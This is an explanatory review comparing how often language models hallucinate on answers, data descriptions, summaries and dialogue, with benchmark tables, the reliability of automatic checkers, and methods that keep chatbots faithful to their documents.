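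Thomson and Reiter hoped that others would find cheaper methods, and a competition followed. *Generation Challenges* (2021) explains that the organisers used the same procedure to mark errors in 90 basketball reports. They gave entrants 60 of these for training and kept the other 30 for the test.

### Language models as annotators

Language models can now annotate error spans much more cheaply than people can. The model receives the data, the text and the instructions written for human annotators, and lists the wrong words with a category and a reason for each. Kasner and Dušek used GPT-4 this way, alongside crowdworkers, to measure error rates on new data.

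*LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compared how six language models and crowdworkers who had passed a test checked 1,200 weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports. OpenAI's o3-mini agreed most with the crowdworkers, with an F1 of 0.33 when both the words and the category had to match. Llama 3.3 70B agreed least, at 0.18. The best models' agreement with the crowdworkers, though low, mostly matched or exceeded the agreement between two crowdworkers. Checking 1,000 texts cost about $3.60 with o3-mini and $500 with people.

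The researchers also judged individual markings without knowing which model had made them. They considered 52 of 108 markings by models fully correct. In a separate sample, 49 of 108 markings by crowdworkers were correct. The models' sample gave rare categories as much weight as common ones, so these figures do not show how often a typical marking is right. Correct markings by the models overlapped only partly with those by people, which suggests that each group missed errors the other found. Some of the models' mistakes were serious, such as a false claim that the data contained no wind speeds.

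The choice of annotator can change an error rate considerably. In the same 1,200 texts, people found at least one error in 71%, GPT-4o in 95% and DeepSeek-R1 in 56%. Two studies with different annotators may therefore report very different rates for equally accurate systems.

Language models are more reliable as judges when comparing systems than when marking individual errors. Song and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro check the same descriptions of data. Their judgements correlated at 0.58 for the words they marked, 0.67 for the number of errors in each text and 0.96 for each system's average. GPT-5.1's system averages also correlated with human averages at above 0.90.

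The judges agreed much less about additions (statements the data could not confirm) than about contradictions (facts that conflicted with the data). The correlation between their error counts for each text was 0.26 for additions and 0.68 for contradictions. The human annotators also agreed well about contradictions (an alpha of 0.81) but much less about additions. A judge is more likely to recognise a wrong opening year than to decide correctly whether a blank field supports "no WiFi".

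### What a checker can settle

Span annotation doesn't work well for omissions, because there are no words to mark. Song and colleagues told their judges to ignore missing facts and measured coverage separately, to make sure the more accurate systems weren't simply writing less. For a short record, a program can list the fields that the description leaves out. For a basketball game with hundreds of values, somebody first has to decide which ones belong in the report.

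Ramnath and colleagues found that 73.4% of their conversation summaries left out at least one detail and 29.7% left out an entire turn. These figures do not measure how many summaries were too incomplete to be useful, and the researchers describe incompleteness as a grey area that depends on the reader.

Records also make it easier to check what the text does include. A program can compare 840 with 790 without interpreting either number, but descriptions of data still contain words that need judgement. In the basketball reports, all three annotators identified the error in the same way for 124 of the 184 wrong numbers, but for only 29 of the 80 other wrong words. Most claims in a summary need this kind of judgement, because the article expresses them in words too.

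A summary can also paraphrase its source and omit details at the same time. A summary of the dulaglutide abstract that says only "dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo" would probably pass a one-way entailment check, since the abstract's more detailed statement implies it. A two-way check would flag the missing dose and duration, but it would also flag every harmless omission. Deciding which details the reader needs takes some knowledge of medicine and of the summary's purpose.

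## What happens when the same models and checkers are tested across settings?

Most studies of hallucination cover one task and use their own models, annotators and rules for what counts as an error, so their hallucination rates can't show whether one task is harder than another. A fairer comparison tests the same models on several tasks and judges all their output by the same rules. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) did this for six models from 2023: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2.

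### Six models and three tasks

The models produced 17,790 responses to 2,965 inputs. They had three tasks:

- **Answers.** The model answered an everyday question from three retrieved passages, or replied that it was unable to answer if the passages didn't contain the information.
- **Descriptions.** The model wrote 100–200 words about a restaurant or nightlife venue, using a record from the review site Yelp. The record had fields such as parking, reservations and WiFi, along with up to three customer reviews.
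- **Summaries.** The model summarised a news article, either from the older CNN and Daily Mail dataset or from recent news.

Two annotators marked the unsupported words in each response, and a third reviewed the response if their markings differed considerably. The first two agreed 91.8% of the time on whether a response contained a hallucination and 78.8% of the time on which words were unsupported.

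Hallucinations appeared in 29.1% of the answers and 68.6% of the descriptions. For summaries, the rate was 30.9% for older news and 27.6% for recent news. Additions were much more common than contradictions, especially in the answers.

Hallucination rates differ greatly between models, which the averages don't show. The next table gives the percentage of each model's responses that contained a hallucination, calculated from the published counts. GPT-4, for example, hallucinated in 48 of 989 answers, 290 of 1,033 descriptions and 74 of 943 summaries.

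| Model | Answers | Descriptions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.9% | 28.1% | 7.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.6% | 26.3% | 5.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 32.4% | 83.5% | 22.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40.3% | 95.2% | 31.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.6% | 86.0% | 46.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 38.2% | 92.7% | 65.4% |

All six models did worst on the descriptions. GPT-4 and Mistral did better on answers than on summaries, while the other four did better on summaries.

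### Why did the descriptions do so badly?

The gap doesn't prove that data are harder to report than text, because the tasks also differed in other ways. For example, models often read a blank field in the data as "no", and the annotators counted this as a hallucination. Niu and colleagues defend this rule by pointing out that the records normally express a negative as "False" or "No", so a blank must mean something else.

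The annotators gave these cases a separate label and used another for additions that might be true, such as an unsupported claim that a restaurant takes credit cards. The labels let readers see how much each rule affects the results.

| Task | Unsupported phrases | From blank fields | Possibly true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 2,927 | Not applicable | 846 (28.9%) |
| Descriptions | 9,290 | 1,642 (17.7%) | 907 (9.8%) |
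| Summaries | 2,072 | Not applicable | 175 (8.4%) |

Misread blank fields accounted for 209 of the 354 unsupported phrases in GPT-4's descriptions (59%), compared with 18% for GPT-3.5 and 13–20% for the other models. Without them, GPT-4 would have 145 unsupported phrases left, which could be in as many as 145 descriptions, or as few as 81 if each misread blank was the only error in its description. GPT-4's rate would then fall from 28.1% to between 7.8% and 14.0%. The lower figure is the same as its rate for summaries.

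Much of the gap for GPT-4 therefore comes from one labelling rule, which also affects how the models rank. GPT-4 had errors in slightly more descriptions than GPT-3.5, but without the misread blanks it would have fewer than half as many unsupported phrases (145 against 315).

Blank fields can't explain the gap for the six models together. By the same calculation, at least 42% of all the descriptions would still contain some other hallucination. Accepting additions that might be true would widen the gap, because such additions were most common in the answers.

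Length explains some of the difference. The descriptions averaged 159 words, the answers 119 and the summaries about 112. Per 100 words, there were 0.94 unsupported phrases in the descriptions, 0.41 in the answers and 0.33 in the summaries. The descriptions had three times as many unsupported phrases as the answers per response, but about 2.3 times as many per 100 words.

The required length could also have encouraged padding, but padding does not appear to be the main cause of the errors. A description had to reach 100 words however little the record contained, so if padding were the main cause, short records should have led to more errors than long ones. Descriptions averaged about 1.5 unsupported phrases whether the record was short, medium or long. For summaries, the word limit depended on the length of the article, and the average rose from 0.29 unsupported phrases to 0.44 as articles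 got longer.

The customer reviews make the task harder to classify because reporting them is closer to summarising than to describing data. One reviewer complained that a restaurant was crowded all the time, and a model wrote that it was "located in a crowded area". Another review praised a bar's happy hour, and a model added that it ran daily from 4 pm to 7 pm.

Niu and colleagues attribute many of the errors to the structured data, particularly opening times and other attributes, but don't report how many came from the fields and how many from the reviews. The position of the errors supports their explanation. In answers and summaries, hallucinations were most common near the end, but in descriptions many came in the first half, where the models tended to report the business's attributes.

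The answers can't substitute for dialogue either. Each question came with its passages and had no earlier turns, so the models never had to work out what "it" referred to, respond to small talk or correct an earlier reply.

### Newer models on the same tasks

Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, reused the RAGTruth sources to test newer models. Their method, FaithJudge, uses OpenAI's o3-mini as an LLM judge. Before each assessment, FaithJudge gives o3-mini other models' responses to the same source, with the hallucinations marked by people.

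These examples make the judge more accurate, particularly on data. Balanced accuracy rose from 75.1% with an ordinary prompt to 85.1% with FaithJudge for descriptions of data, from 81.6% to 85.4% for answers, and from 80.3% to 84.9% for summaries. Because FaithJudge is about equally accurate on all three tasks, it is better suited to comparing them than the ordinary prompt. But it only works for sources that already have annotated responses, so a company would have to pay people to annotate responses based on its own documents before using it on them.

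Vectara's *FaithJudge Hallucinations Benchmark* (2025) lists results for 46 models and settings. Vectara sells software for answering questions from documents, and several of its staff worked on FaithJudge. The table shows the percentage of responses with a hallucination for a selection of models. The last column uses the deliberately difficult articles from FaithBench.

| Model | Answers | Descriptions | Summaries (RAGTruth) | Summaries (FaithBench) |
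|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.4% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.3% | 8.0% | 11.3% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4o | 5.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 40.3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 10.1% | 22.7% | 12.7% | 45.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.3% | 22.0% | 8.7% | 44.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.2% | 51.3% | 12.7% | 44.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.6% | 88.7% | 64.7% | 75.0% |

Descriptions are still harder for most models. Of the 46 entries, 34 had a higher hallucination rate for descriptions than for RAGTruth summaries, ten had a lower rate and two had the same. The gap is largest among small models. Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated in about four times as many descriptions as summaries, while Gemini 2.5 Pro hallucinated equally often in both. With only 150 sources for each task, a difference as small as GPT-4.1's could be due to chance.

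The choice of articles can affect the hallucination rate more than the task does. Llama 3.3 70B hallucinated in 8.7% of its summaries of RAGTruth articles and 44.4% of its summaries of FaithBench articles. That gap is much larger than the one between its summaries and its descriptions on RAGTruth, so a hallucination rate for summarisation means little without the name of the test.

Tamber and colleagues' selection of sources probably makes the gap between tasks look smaller than it is. They removed any source for which none of the six older models had hallucinated. This can't have removed many business records, because Llama 2 13B alone made errors in 95% of its descriptions. It probably removed many more of the easier questions and articles, where errors were less common. Those that remain are therefore harder than average, while the records are fairly typical.

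### Why leaderboards disagree about the same model

Two other leaderboards produce very different rates. Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* covers only summaries. The August 2025 version used 831 short documents, mostly from the CNN/Daily Mail dataset. Vectara's own detector, HHEM, scored each summary for consistency with its document.

Later in 2025, Vectara replaced these documents with more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, including legal, medical and technical texts. A summary now counts as a hallucination if HHEM scores it below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Refusals don't count, but the leaderboard shows how often each model answered.

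Hallucination rates rose much more for some models than for others on the new articles. GPT-5 had a rate of 1.4% on the old leaderboard, with reasoning set to high, and more than 10% on the new one. GPT-OSS-120B went from 2.4% to more than 10%. But Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rose only from 2.9% to 3.3%, which put it in first place. Vectara found that rates generally increased with the length and complexity of the article. It also changed the prompt, so the new articles may not explain the whole increase.

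Google's FACTS Grounding gives models a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request that needs a long response. The requests include answering questions, summarising and rewriting. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 judge the responses. A response fails if any claim that needs support lacks it, or if the response doesn't properly address the request. The model's score is the average of the two judges' results.

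The next table compares failure rates for five models that appear on all three leaderboards. For FACTS Grounding, the rate is 100% minus the published score. Some model versions and reasoning settings differ slightly between tests.

| Model | Vectara's old leaderboard | FaithJudge, all tasks | FACTS Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% | 6.3% | 30.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.0% | 11.9% | 54.4% |
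| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.5% | 18.6% | 43.9% |
| o4-mini | 4.6% | 25.8% | 70.7% |
| o3 | 6.8% | 17.8% | 63.8% |

GPT-4.1's rate is about 27 times as high on FACTS Grounding as on Vectara's old leaderboard. The tests measure different things, since a vague but accurate response can fail FACTS Grounding, while Vectara leaves refusals out of its rate. Long responses also contain more claims, any one of which can make the whole response fail. GPT-4.1 did better than Claude Sonnet 4 on both of Vectara's tests but worse on FACTS Grounding.

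The judges also make errors. Cheng and colleagues compared their judges with people on 320 responses, and people accepted about 79% of these as supported by the source. The published precision and recall imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted about 77% of the same responses and GPT-5 only 64%. On this sample, the judges' average acceptance rate was about eight points below the human rate. FACTS Grounding may therefore overstate how often models hallucinate, even before it penalises unhelpful responses.

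HHEM has a different weakness, which is in how it ranks models. Tamber and colleagues compared Vectara's old leaderboard, which used HHEM, with human judgements of ten models on FaithBench. The two rankings disagreed about which model was better in 16 of the 45 pairs, while FaithJudge disagreed with the human ranking in six. A random order would disagree in about 22 pairs on average.

Vectara and Google also have a commercial interest in the results. Vectara sells HHEM and a tool for correcting hallucinations, and keeps the articles for its new leaderboard private. Google's models took three of the top four places on FACTS Grounding, which uses a Gemini model as one of its judges. However, Gemini models also took the top three places on FaithJudge, which used an OpenAI model as the judge, so favouritism by the judge is unlikely to explain Google's lead.

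### Do reasoning models hallucinate more?

On Vectara's new leaderboard, Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 all exceeded 10%. These results seem to show that reasoning models hallucinate more, but these models also differ from the leaders in other ways. A better test compares the same model at different reasoning settings, as FaithJudge does for the models in the next table. Reasoning is set to off and on for the Claude models, and to low and high for OpenAI's models.

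| Model | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.6% | 14.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.6% | 18.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.0% | 16.2% |
| o3 | 20.5% | 18.6% |
| o3-mini | 11.9% | 12.5% |
| o4-mini | 28.0% | 29.9% |

Extra reasoning improved Claude Opus 4 but made little difference to the other models tested. Half of Opus 4's improvement was on descriptions, where its hallucination rate fell from 22.7% to 13.3%. On Vectara's old leaderboard, GPT-5's rate fell from 4.9% with minimal reasoning to 1.4% with high reasoning.

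DeepSeek's models show why comparing different models can mislead. On the same leaderboard, the original version of its reasoning model R1 had a hallucination rate of 14.3%, against 3.9% for its general model V3. In later versions, the rates were 7.7% for R1 and 8.0% for V3. FACTS Grounding doesn't show a general disadvantage for reasoning models either. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 74.2%, while o3 and o4-mini, which are also reasoning models, scored below 40%.

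These results apply mainly to sources that contain the necessary information. Reasoning made one Qwen model much more likely to answer when the text lacked the answer, and step-by-step reasoning made Llama 3.1 70B less faithful to documents that conflicted with its training. Longer reasoning may make a model better at finding a value in a record but also more likely to work out an answer that the source doesn't give.

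### Do checkers work on other tasks?

A checker's results on one set of texts can poorly predict its results on another, even when both sets are summaries. Tamber and colleagues tested several checkers on four sets. The table gives their balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50%.

| Checker | Older systems' summaries | RAGTruth news | Council meetings | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrueTeacher | 77.6% | 61.6% | 57.4% | 53.3% |
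| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% |

The first three are models trained to detect hallucinations. They scored within about three points of one another on summaries by older systems, but up to 21 points apart on meetings. A developer who compared them only on the older summaries would not see the larger gap. TrueTeacher is larger than the other two, so size alone doesn't make a checker work on new material.

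Training on similar data didn't guarantee good results either. HHEM-2.1-Open, the free version of Vectara's detector, was trained partly on RAGTruth's training examples but scored only 64.4% on RAGTruth's summaries. All four checkers did badly on FaithBench, partly because FaithBench selected articles on which the detectors TrueTeacher, HHEM and GPT-4o disagreed.

Niu and colleagues tested checkers on all three RAGTruth tasks. They prompted GPT-4 Turbo to detect hallucinations and trained Llama 2 13B to do so using annotated examples from every task. In the next table, precision is the share of flagged responses that contained a hallucination, and recall is the share of responses containing hallucinations that the checker flagged.

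| Task | GPT-4 Turbo, precision | GPT-4 Turbo, recall | Trained Llama 2, precision | Trained Llama 2, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 33.2% | 90.6% | 61.6% | 76.3% |
| Descriptions | 64.3% | 100.0% | 85.4% | 91.0% |
| Summaries | 31.5% | 97.6% | 64.0% | 54.9% |

A checker that flagged every description would do about as well on descriptions as GPT-4 Turbo. Its recall would be 100%, and its precision would equal the share of descriptions with a hallucination, which was 68.6% in the full dataset. GPT-4 Turbo's higher precision on descriptions therefore reflects how often the models made errors there, and doesn't show that GPT-4 Turbo could tell which descriptions contained hallucinations.

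The trained checker was more selective, but it still found 91.0% of the hallucinated descriptions and only 54.9% of the hallucinated summaries. One likely reason is that most of the hallucinations it learned from were in descriptions. Summaries were also the hardest when it had to mark the exact hallucinated words, but this time answers were easier than descriptions, with an F1 of 58.2% for answers, 53.5% for descriptions and 38.8% for summaries.

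This checker was trained on all three tasks, so its results don't show how well it would do on a new one. Evidence from dialogue suggests that accuracy can fall even when the task stays the same. FaithCritic did much worse on the chatbot replies in BEGIN than on its own test set. Moving to structured data is a bigger change, because a checker trained on prose has to interpret field names, nested values and blanks. Niu and colleagues had to tell their prompted checkers that a blank means the value is unknown.

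### The missing conversations

RAGTruth and FaithJudge include answers, descriptions and summaries, but no conversations. Vectara's leaderboard has only summaries. FACTS Grounding comes a little closer to dialogue, because some of its requests sound like messages to a chatbot, such as one where the user mentions a sister in New York before asking about window-cleaning robots. But each request comes with a document and no earlier replies.

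HaluEval, a 2023 benchmark, covers dialogue, question answering and summarisation, but not data-to-text generation. According to Tamber and colleagues, it contains hallucinations generated by ChatGPT. This makes it useful for testing checkers, but Niu and colleagues point out that artificial errors can differ from those that models make in normal use.

Results from separate tests can't be combined to compare how often a model hallucinates in conversation and in other tasks. On FaithJudge, GPT-4o hallucinated in 5.0% of its answers, 10.0% of its RAGTruth summaries and 20.0% of its descriptions. In the conversations collected by Katsis and colleagues, annotators rated the faithfulness of its replies from 1 to 4. An average rating can't be converted into a share of replies with errors, because it could come from many slightly flawed replies or a few very bad ones. Scores on MTRAG-UN, which tests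 harder conversations, can't be converted either, because they also depend on whether the model was right to answer.

A direct comparison would need to present the same facts in all three settings. A model could describe the Harbour Hotel's record, summarise an article with the same information, and answer a guest's questions from that article over several turns. The same annotators would then mark all three outputs, using one rule for blank fields and another for true statements that are not in the source.

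Even with the same facts, the settings would test different abilities. A summary or description can leave out WiFi when the source doesn't cover it, but a chatbot asked about WiFi has to address it. The researchers would have to decide how many of the guest's questions should have no answer in the source, and that decision alone could make dialogue look like the setting least or most prone to hallucination.

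## What keeps a chatbot to its document, and at what cost?

Developers can intervene before a chatbot writes its reply, while it writes, or once it has a draft. Most of the methods below reduce unsupported content, but some also make the chatbot copy more from the document, give vaguer replies or decline to answer more often.

### Searching before answering

In 2021, many chatbots answered entirely from knowledge stored in their parameters. Shuster and colleagues took one such model, BART, and added a search program that fetched passages from all of Wikipedia. They tried several ways of combining the passages. RAG-Sequence drafts a whole reply from each passage and weighs the drafts against one another. RAG-Token predicts each word from all the passages, so a reply can mix facts from several. FiD-RAG processes the passages separately but draws on all of them together as it writes.

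Researchers from the same laboratory judged 100 replies from each system, on topics that were not in the training data.

| System | Passages | Replies with a factual error | Engaging replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART without search | 0 | 68.2% | 85.5% |
| RAG-Sequence | 5 | 9.6% | 71.2% |
| RAG-Token | 5 | 17.0% | 77.4% |
| RAG-Token | 25 | 21.5% | 81.9% |
| FiD-RAG | 5 | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| FiD-RAG | 25 | 19.8% | 81.4% |

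Search removed most of the errors but made the replies somewhat less engaging. Shuster and colleagues attribute this drop to some models sticking too closely to their passages. With 100 replies per system, only RAG-Sequence was clearly less engaging than BART. More passages did not make the replies more accurate, and FiD-RAG made more than twice as many errors with 25 passages as with five.

Search also did not stop the models from inventing feelings. In a chat about the footballer Thierry Henry, BART wrote that he was born in 1931 and had played for England's youth teams. With search, the models gave the correct year, 1977, but began their replies with "I love him too!" The judges were looking for factual errors, so they probably did not count this remark.

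### Labelling the kind of reply

Wizard of Wikipedia contains supported replies as well as anecdotes, but an ordinary model has no way of knowing which kind the developer wants. The method in *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features* tells it, using labels called control tokens. Before training, a program labels each human reply in three ways:

- whether it contains a first-person pronoun such as "I"
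- whether the share of its words that come from the evidence is high, medium or low
- whether an entailment model judges that the evidence supports it

During training, the model sees these labels along with the conversation and the evidence. It learns to associate replies such as "I stayed there last year" with the labels for first-person, low-overlap and unsupported replies. In use, the developer always sets the labels to no first person, high overlap and supported. The program counted only 23% of the training replies as supported by the evidence, so training on those alone would have meant discarding most of the data.

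With control tokens, the share of T5's replies that the entailment model judged supported rose from 45.1% to 89.0%. The researchers also had the model write up to ten replies, stopping when one passed all three checks. This method needs no retraining and raised the share to 74.7% on its own. Combining the two methods raised it to 94.0%. These results overstate the gains because the same checks both steered the model and scored it, as the researchers acknowledge.

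The audit by Dziri and colleagues tested this method as the model CTRL, and it gives a fairer picture because people judged the replies. The table shows the results for Wizard of Wikipedia. "Uncooperative" again means that a reply doesn't fit the conversation.

| Type of reply | Human workers | GPT-2 | GPT-2 with control tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains unsupported content | 62.0% | 81.2% | 36.0% |
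| Supported and cooperative | 24.1% | 11.7% | 19.5% |
| Supported but uncooperative | 8.5% | 3.6% | 42.0% |

Control tokens cut GPT-2's hallucination rate by 45 percentage points, but uncooperative replies rose by 38 points and good replies by only eight. The token for high overlap with the document encourages copying, which accounted for most of the uncooperative replies. If a user asks whether the Harbour Hotel is near the station, such a model might recite the hotel's opening year, number of rooms and prices instead of answering.

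The benefit was smaller on the other two datasets, which have longer documents. The hallucination rate fell from 81.5% to 67.0% on CMU-DoG and from 79.0% to 65.2% on Topical-Chat. When it hallucinated, ordinary GPT-2 mostly invented opinions and experiences, while the version with control tokens mostly added facts.

### Correcting names against a knowledge graph

*Neural Path Hunter* (Dziri, Madotto and colleagues, 2021) corrected a chatbot's replies after the model had written them. The chatbot answered from a knowledge graph, a network of facts such as (*The BFG*, written by, Roald Dahl).

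People judged 1,500 replies by GPT-2, and most of the hallucinations they found brought in material from outside the graph, often the wrong name or title. The rate depended on how the model picked its words. When it always took the likeliest word, 21.3% of replies contained a hallucination and 9.7% were vague. When it drew from the 20 likeliest words, 40.3% contained a hallucination and 4.7% were vague. This supports the audit's later suggestion that random choice leads a model away from the correct reply, but it also shows that always taking the likeliest word makes replies vaguer.

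Neural Path Hunter then repairs each reply in four steps:

1. A classifier marks the names that look wrong. It learned to do this from human replies that the researchers had corrupted, either by substituting another name of the same type or by swapping the subject and object of a fact.
2. The system blanks out the marked names.
3. A language model turns each gap and its context into a search of the facts near the topic in the graph.
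4. The name from the best-matching fact fills the gap.

In one conversation, GPT-2 said that Roald Dahl had written *The Time Machine* and *The Invisible Man*. The repaired reply named *The BFG* and *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory* instead. Dziri and colleagues report that faithfulness improved, in relative terms, by 20.35% on an automatic question-based measure and by 39.98% in human judgements.

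The method suits lists of books and films better than open conversation, because it can replace a name but can't remove an anecdote or an unsupported claim such as "no WiFi". It must also fill every gap, so when the graph doesn't contain the answer, the repaired reply may state a true fact that doesn't answer the question.

### Rewriting the training conversations

For *FaithDial*, Dziri and colleagues addressed the problem in the data itself by hiring ten trained crowdworkers to correct 5,649 conversations from Wizard of Wikipedia. The workers edited 84.7% of the wizards' replies, 21,447 in all. They also changed 28.1% of the other speakers' messages, mostly because those messages no longer made sense after the edits.

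The new wizard had to act as a bot that relied only on the supplied snippet. Workers removed unsupported content but could not copy the snippet in its place. If the snippet didn't contain the answer, the wizard had to say so and offer something relevant from the snippet. In one conversation, the original wizard claimed to love surfing. The rewritten one said that a bot cannot surf, sympathised with the user's fear of sharks and explained what surfers do.

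The next table compares versions of T5 on 200 replies each. Human judges rated cooperation and engagement from 1 to 4, but only for replies they had found faithful.

| Version of T5 | Hallucinated replies | Cooperation | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Wizard of Wikipedia | 55.8% | 2.97 | 1.72 |
| The same, with control tokens | 44.2% | 1.97 | 1.33 |
| The same, with loss truncation | 42.5% | 2.87 | 1.83 |
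| Trained on FaithDial | 23.2% | 3.63 | 2.33 |
| The same, with control tokens | 20.8% | 2.55 | 2.10 |
| The same, with extra training to tell faithful replies from altered ones | 19.9% | 3.79 | 2.60 |

The ratings are better used to compare models than as absolute scores, because one published average for a third quality, originality of wording, is below the supposed minimum of 1.

Control tokens lowered cooperation by about a point with either dataset. Loss truncation, Kang and Hashimoto's method of ignoring the training examples a model predicts worst, reduced hallucination about as much on the original data with hardly any loss of cooperation. Training on the rewritten conversations reduced hallucination further and improved both cooperation and engagement. Faithfulness and cooperation therefore don't always conflict. The original conversations contained few replies that were both faithful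 and conversational, so a model pushed towards faithfulness had little to imitate except the document. FaithDial added thousands of replies that were both.

The benefit carried over only partly to other kinds of document. On Topical-Chat, T5 hallucinated in 71.4% of its replies after training on Topical-Chat itself and in 41.0% after training on FaithDial. Cooperation fell from 3.53 to 3.07 and engagement from 2.56 to 2.20. On CMU-DoG, the hallucination rate fell from 68.4% to 48.4%, while cooperation fell slightly and engagement rose.

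### Looking ahead before choosing a word

Retraining a large model is expensive and can damage its other abilities. Choi, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *KCTS*, left the model unchanged and altered how it picked its words. They looked for the reply *y* with the highest value of

p(*y* | *x*) × f(*y*, *k*)

where *x* is the prompt, *k* is the document, p is the model's own probability for the reply, and f is a detector's estimate of the chance that the document supports it.

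The detector has to judge replies before the model finishes them. To train it, Choi and colleagues cut human replies off at a random point and had a language model complete them, with settings that encouraged mistakes. They labelled every token before the cut as supported and every token after it as unsupported, to teach the detector to recognise where a reply stops being supported by its document. For dialogue, they also paired replies with unrelated documents and labelled every token as unsupported.

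To choose each token, KCTS runs a tree search, a technique familiar from programs that play Go:

1. Starting from the reply so far, it follows the most promising continuation it has already explored.
2. It extends that continuation with several of the model's likeliest next tokens.
3. The detector scores the result.
4. The score updates the average for every token along the path.

After a fixed number of rounds, KCTS adds the token that the search has visited most often. In step 1, it compares the options using this formula:

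*Q* + *c* · *p* · √*N* / (1 + *n*)

*Q* is the average support score of the continuations tried through that token, and *p* is the model's probability for the token. The search has visited the token *n* times and the point before it *N* times. The constant *c* sets how much the search favours likely tokens it has hardly tried. Suppose a reply begins "The Harbour Hotel has 40 rooms and". The model may give "no" a higher probability than "moderate", but if the continuations through "no" lead to "no WiFi", their low scores will steer the search towards "moderate prices".

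Choi and colleagues tested KCTS with Flan-T5 XL, a 3-billion-parameter model, on Wizard of Wikipedia and on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Three people rated 100 chatbot replies and 50 summaries per system on a scale of 1 to 3. FUDGE is an earlier method that adjusts each word using a detector but doesn't look ahead.

| System | Support, dialogue | Relevance, dialogue | Copied replies | Support, summaries | Completeness, summaries |
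|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 XL | 1.95 | 2.30 | 12% | 2.60 | 2.13 |
| With FUDGE | 2.19 | 2.35 | 21% | 2.90 | 2.31 |
| With KCTS | 2.37 | 2.55 | 17% | 2.97 | 2.40 |
| ChatGPT, early 2023 | 2.62 | 2.73 | 4% | 2.93 | 2.88 |

Unlike control tokens, KCTS made the replies more relevant as well as better supported, though copying increased a little. It also worked on both tasks. But two of the three raters were authors of the study, and the raters agreed only weakly about completeness (an alpha of 0.19). The chatbot's replies also scored lower on an automatic measure of naturalness, at 62.3 compared with 71.7 before. ChatGPT, a stronger model, did better on dialogue without any such search.

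The search also takes computing time, because each round runs both the model and the detector again. KCTS can save time by searching only for the first few tokens and leaving the rest to the model. On an automatic measure of how well the document supports a reply, Flan-T5 scored 75.7 without the search, 85.9 when KCTS chose the first five tokens and 91.8 when it chose 32. A reply's opening words evidently have a large effect on whether the rest sticks to the document.

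Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Cause-Effect Look at Alleviating Hallucination of Knowledge-grounded Dialogue Generation*, addressed the opposite danger, in which a chatbot relies too much on a passage that doesn't fit the conversation. Their method runs the model with the whole conversation and again with only the latest message, supplying the passage both times. It picks the word *w* with the highest value of

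p(*w* | conversation, passage) − λ p(*w* | latest message, passage)

The method penalises words that the model would have taken from the passage regardless of what the user had said earlier. The weight λ shrinks by 70% with each word, so the method mainly affects the start of the reply. In tests on Chinese conversations, Yu and colleagues report less hallucination without a significant loss of quality.

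### Checking a podcast turn by turn

Podcast scripts combine features of dialogue and summarisation, because a model writes both sides of a conversation whose content must all come from one document. Dutta, Dhamecha and Shivaswamy (2026), in *On Improving Faithfulness of Podcasts from Documents*, had five models write scripts from about 1,500 academic, legal, policy, financial and medical documents of 2 to 50 pages. In the scripts, a host asked questions and an expert answered them.

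GPT-4o rated how well the document supported each turn, on a scale of 1 to 5. GPT-4o's scripts had the highest average, at 3.89, followed by Qwen2.5-32B's at 3.75. GPT-4o was rating its own work, but a Qwen model used as a second judge also rated GPT-4o's scripts above its own. Averaged over the five models, scripts from academic papers scored lowest, at 3.38, and those from policy documents highest, at 4.05. All five models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

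These averages do not show how many turns contained an unsupported claim. The judge's scores for individual turns correlated only moderately with people's scores (0.63). For FaithCritic, which was trained on short chatbot replies, the correlation was only 0.15.

Some of the additions were true. In a separate example, NotebookLM wrote a podcast about the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The script mentioned ChatGPT, which did not exist until five years later, as part of the paper's legacy. A listener might welcome this background but wrongly assume it came from the paper.

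Dutta and colleagues then developed a repair system, catch-n-repair. To get training data, they prompted a Llama model to write scripts containing information from outside the document, then had the same model label each turn as faithful or not. They trained a smaller Llama model, the detector, on about 27,000 of these turns. When the detector flags a turn in a new script, the model that wrote it must rewrite it using only facts stated in the document. It does this before writing the next turn, so later turns can't build on the mistake.

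The next table gives results for the best model and the smallest, with 20 documents in each row. Coverage, also scored from 1 to 5, measures how much of the document's important content the script includes.

| Model and documents | Support before | Support after | Coverage before | Coverage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, same five fields | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4o, other fields | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
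| Qwen2.5-14B, same five fields | 4.1 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, other fields | 3.7 | 4.1 | 3.4 | 3.3 |

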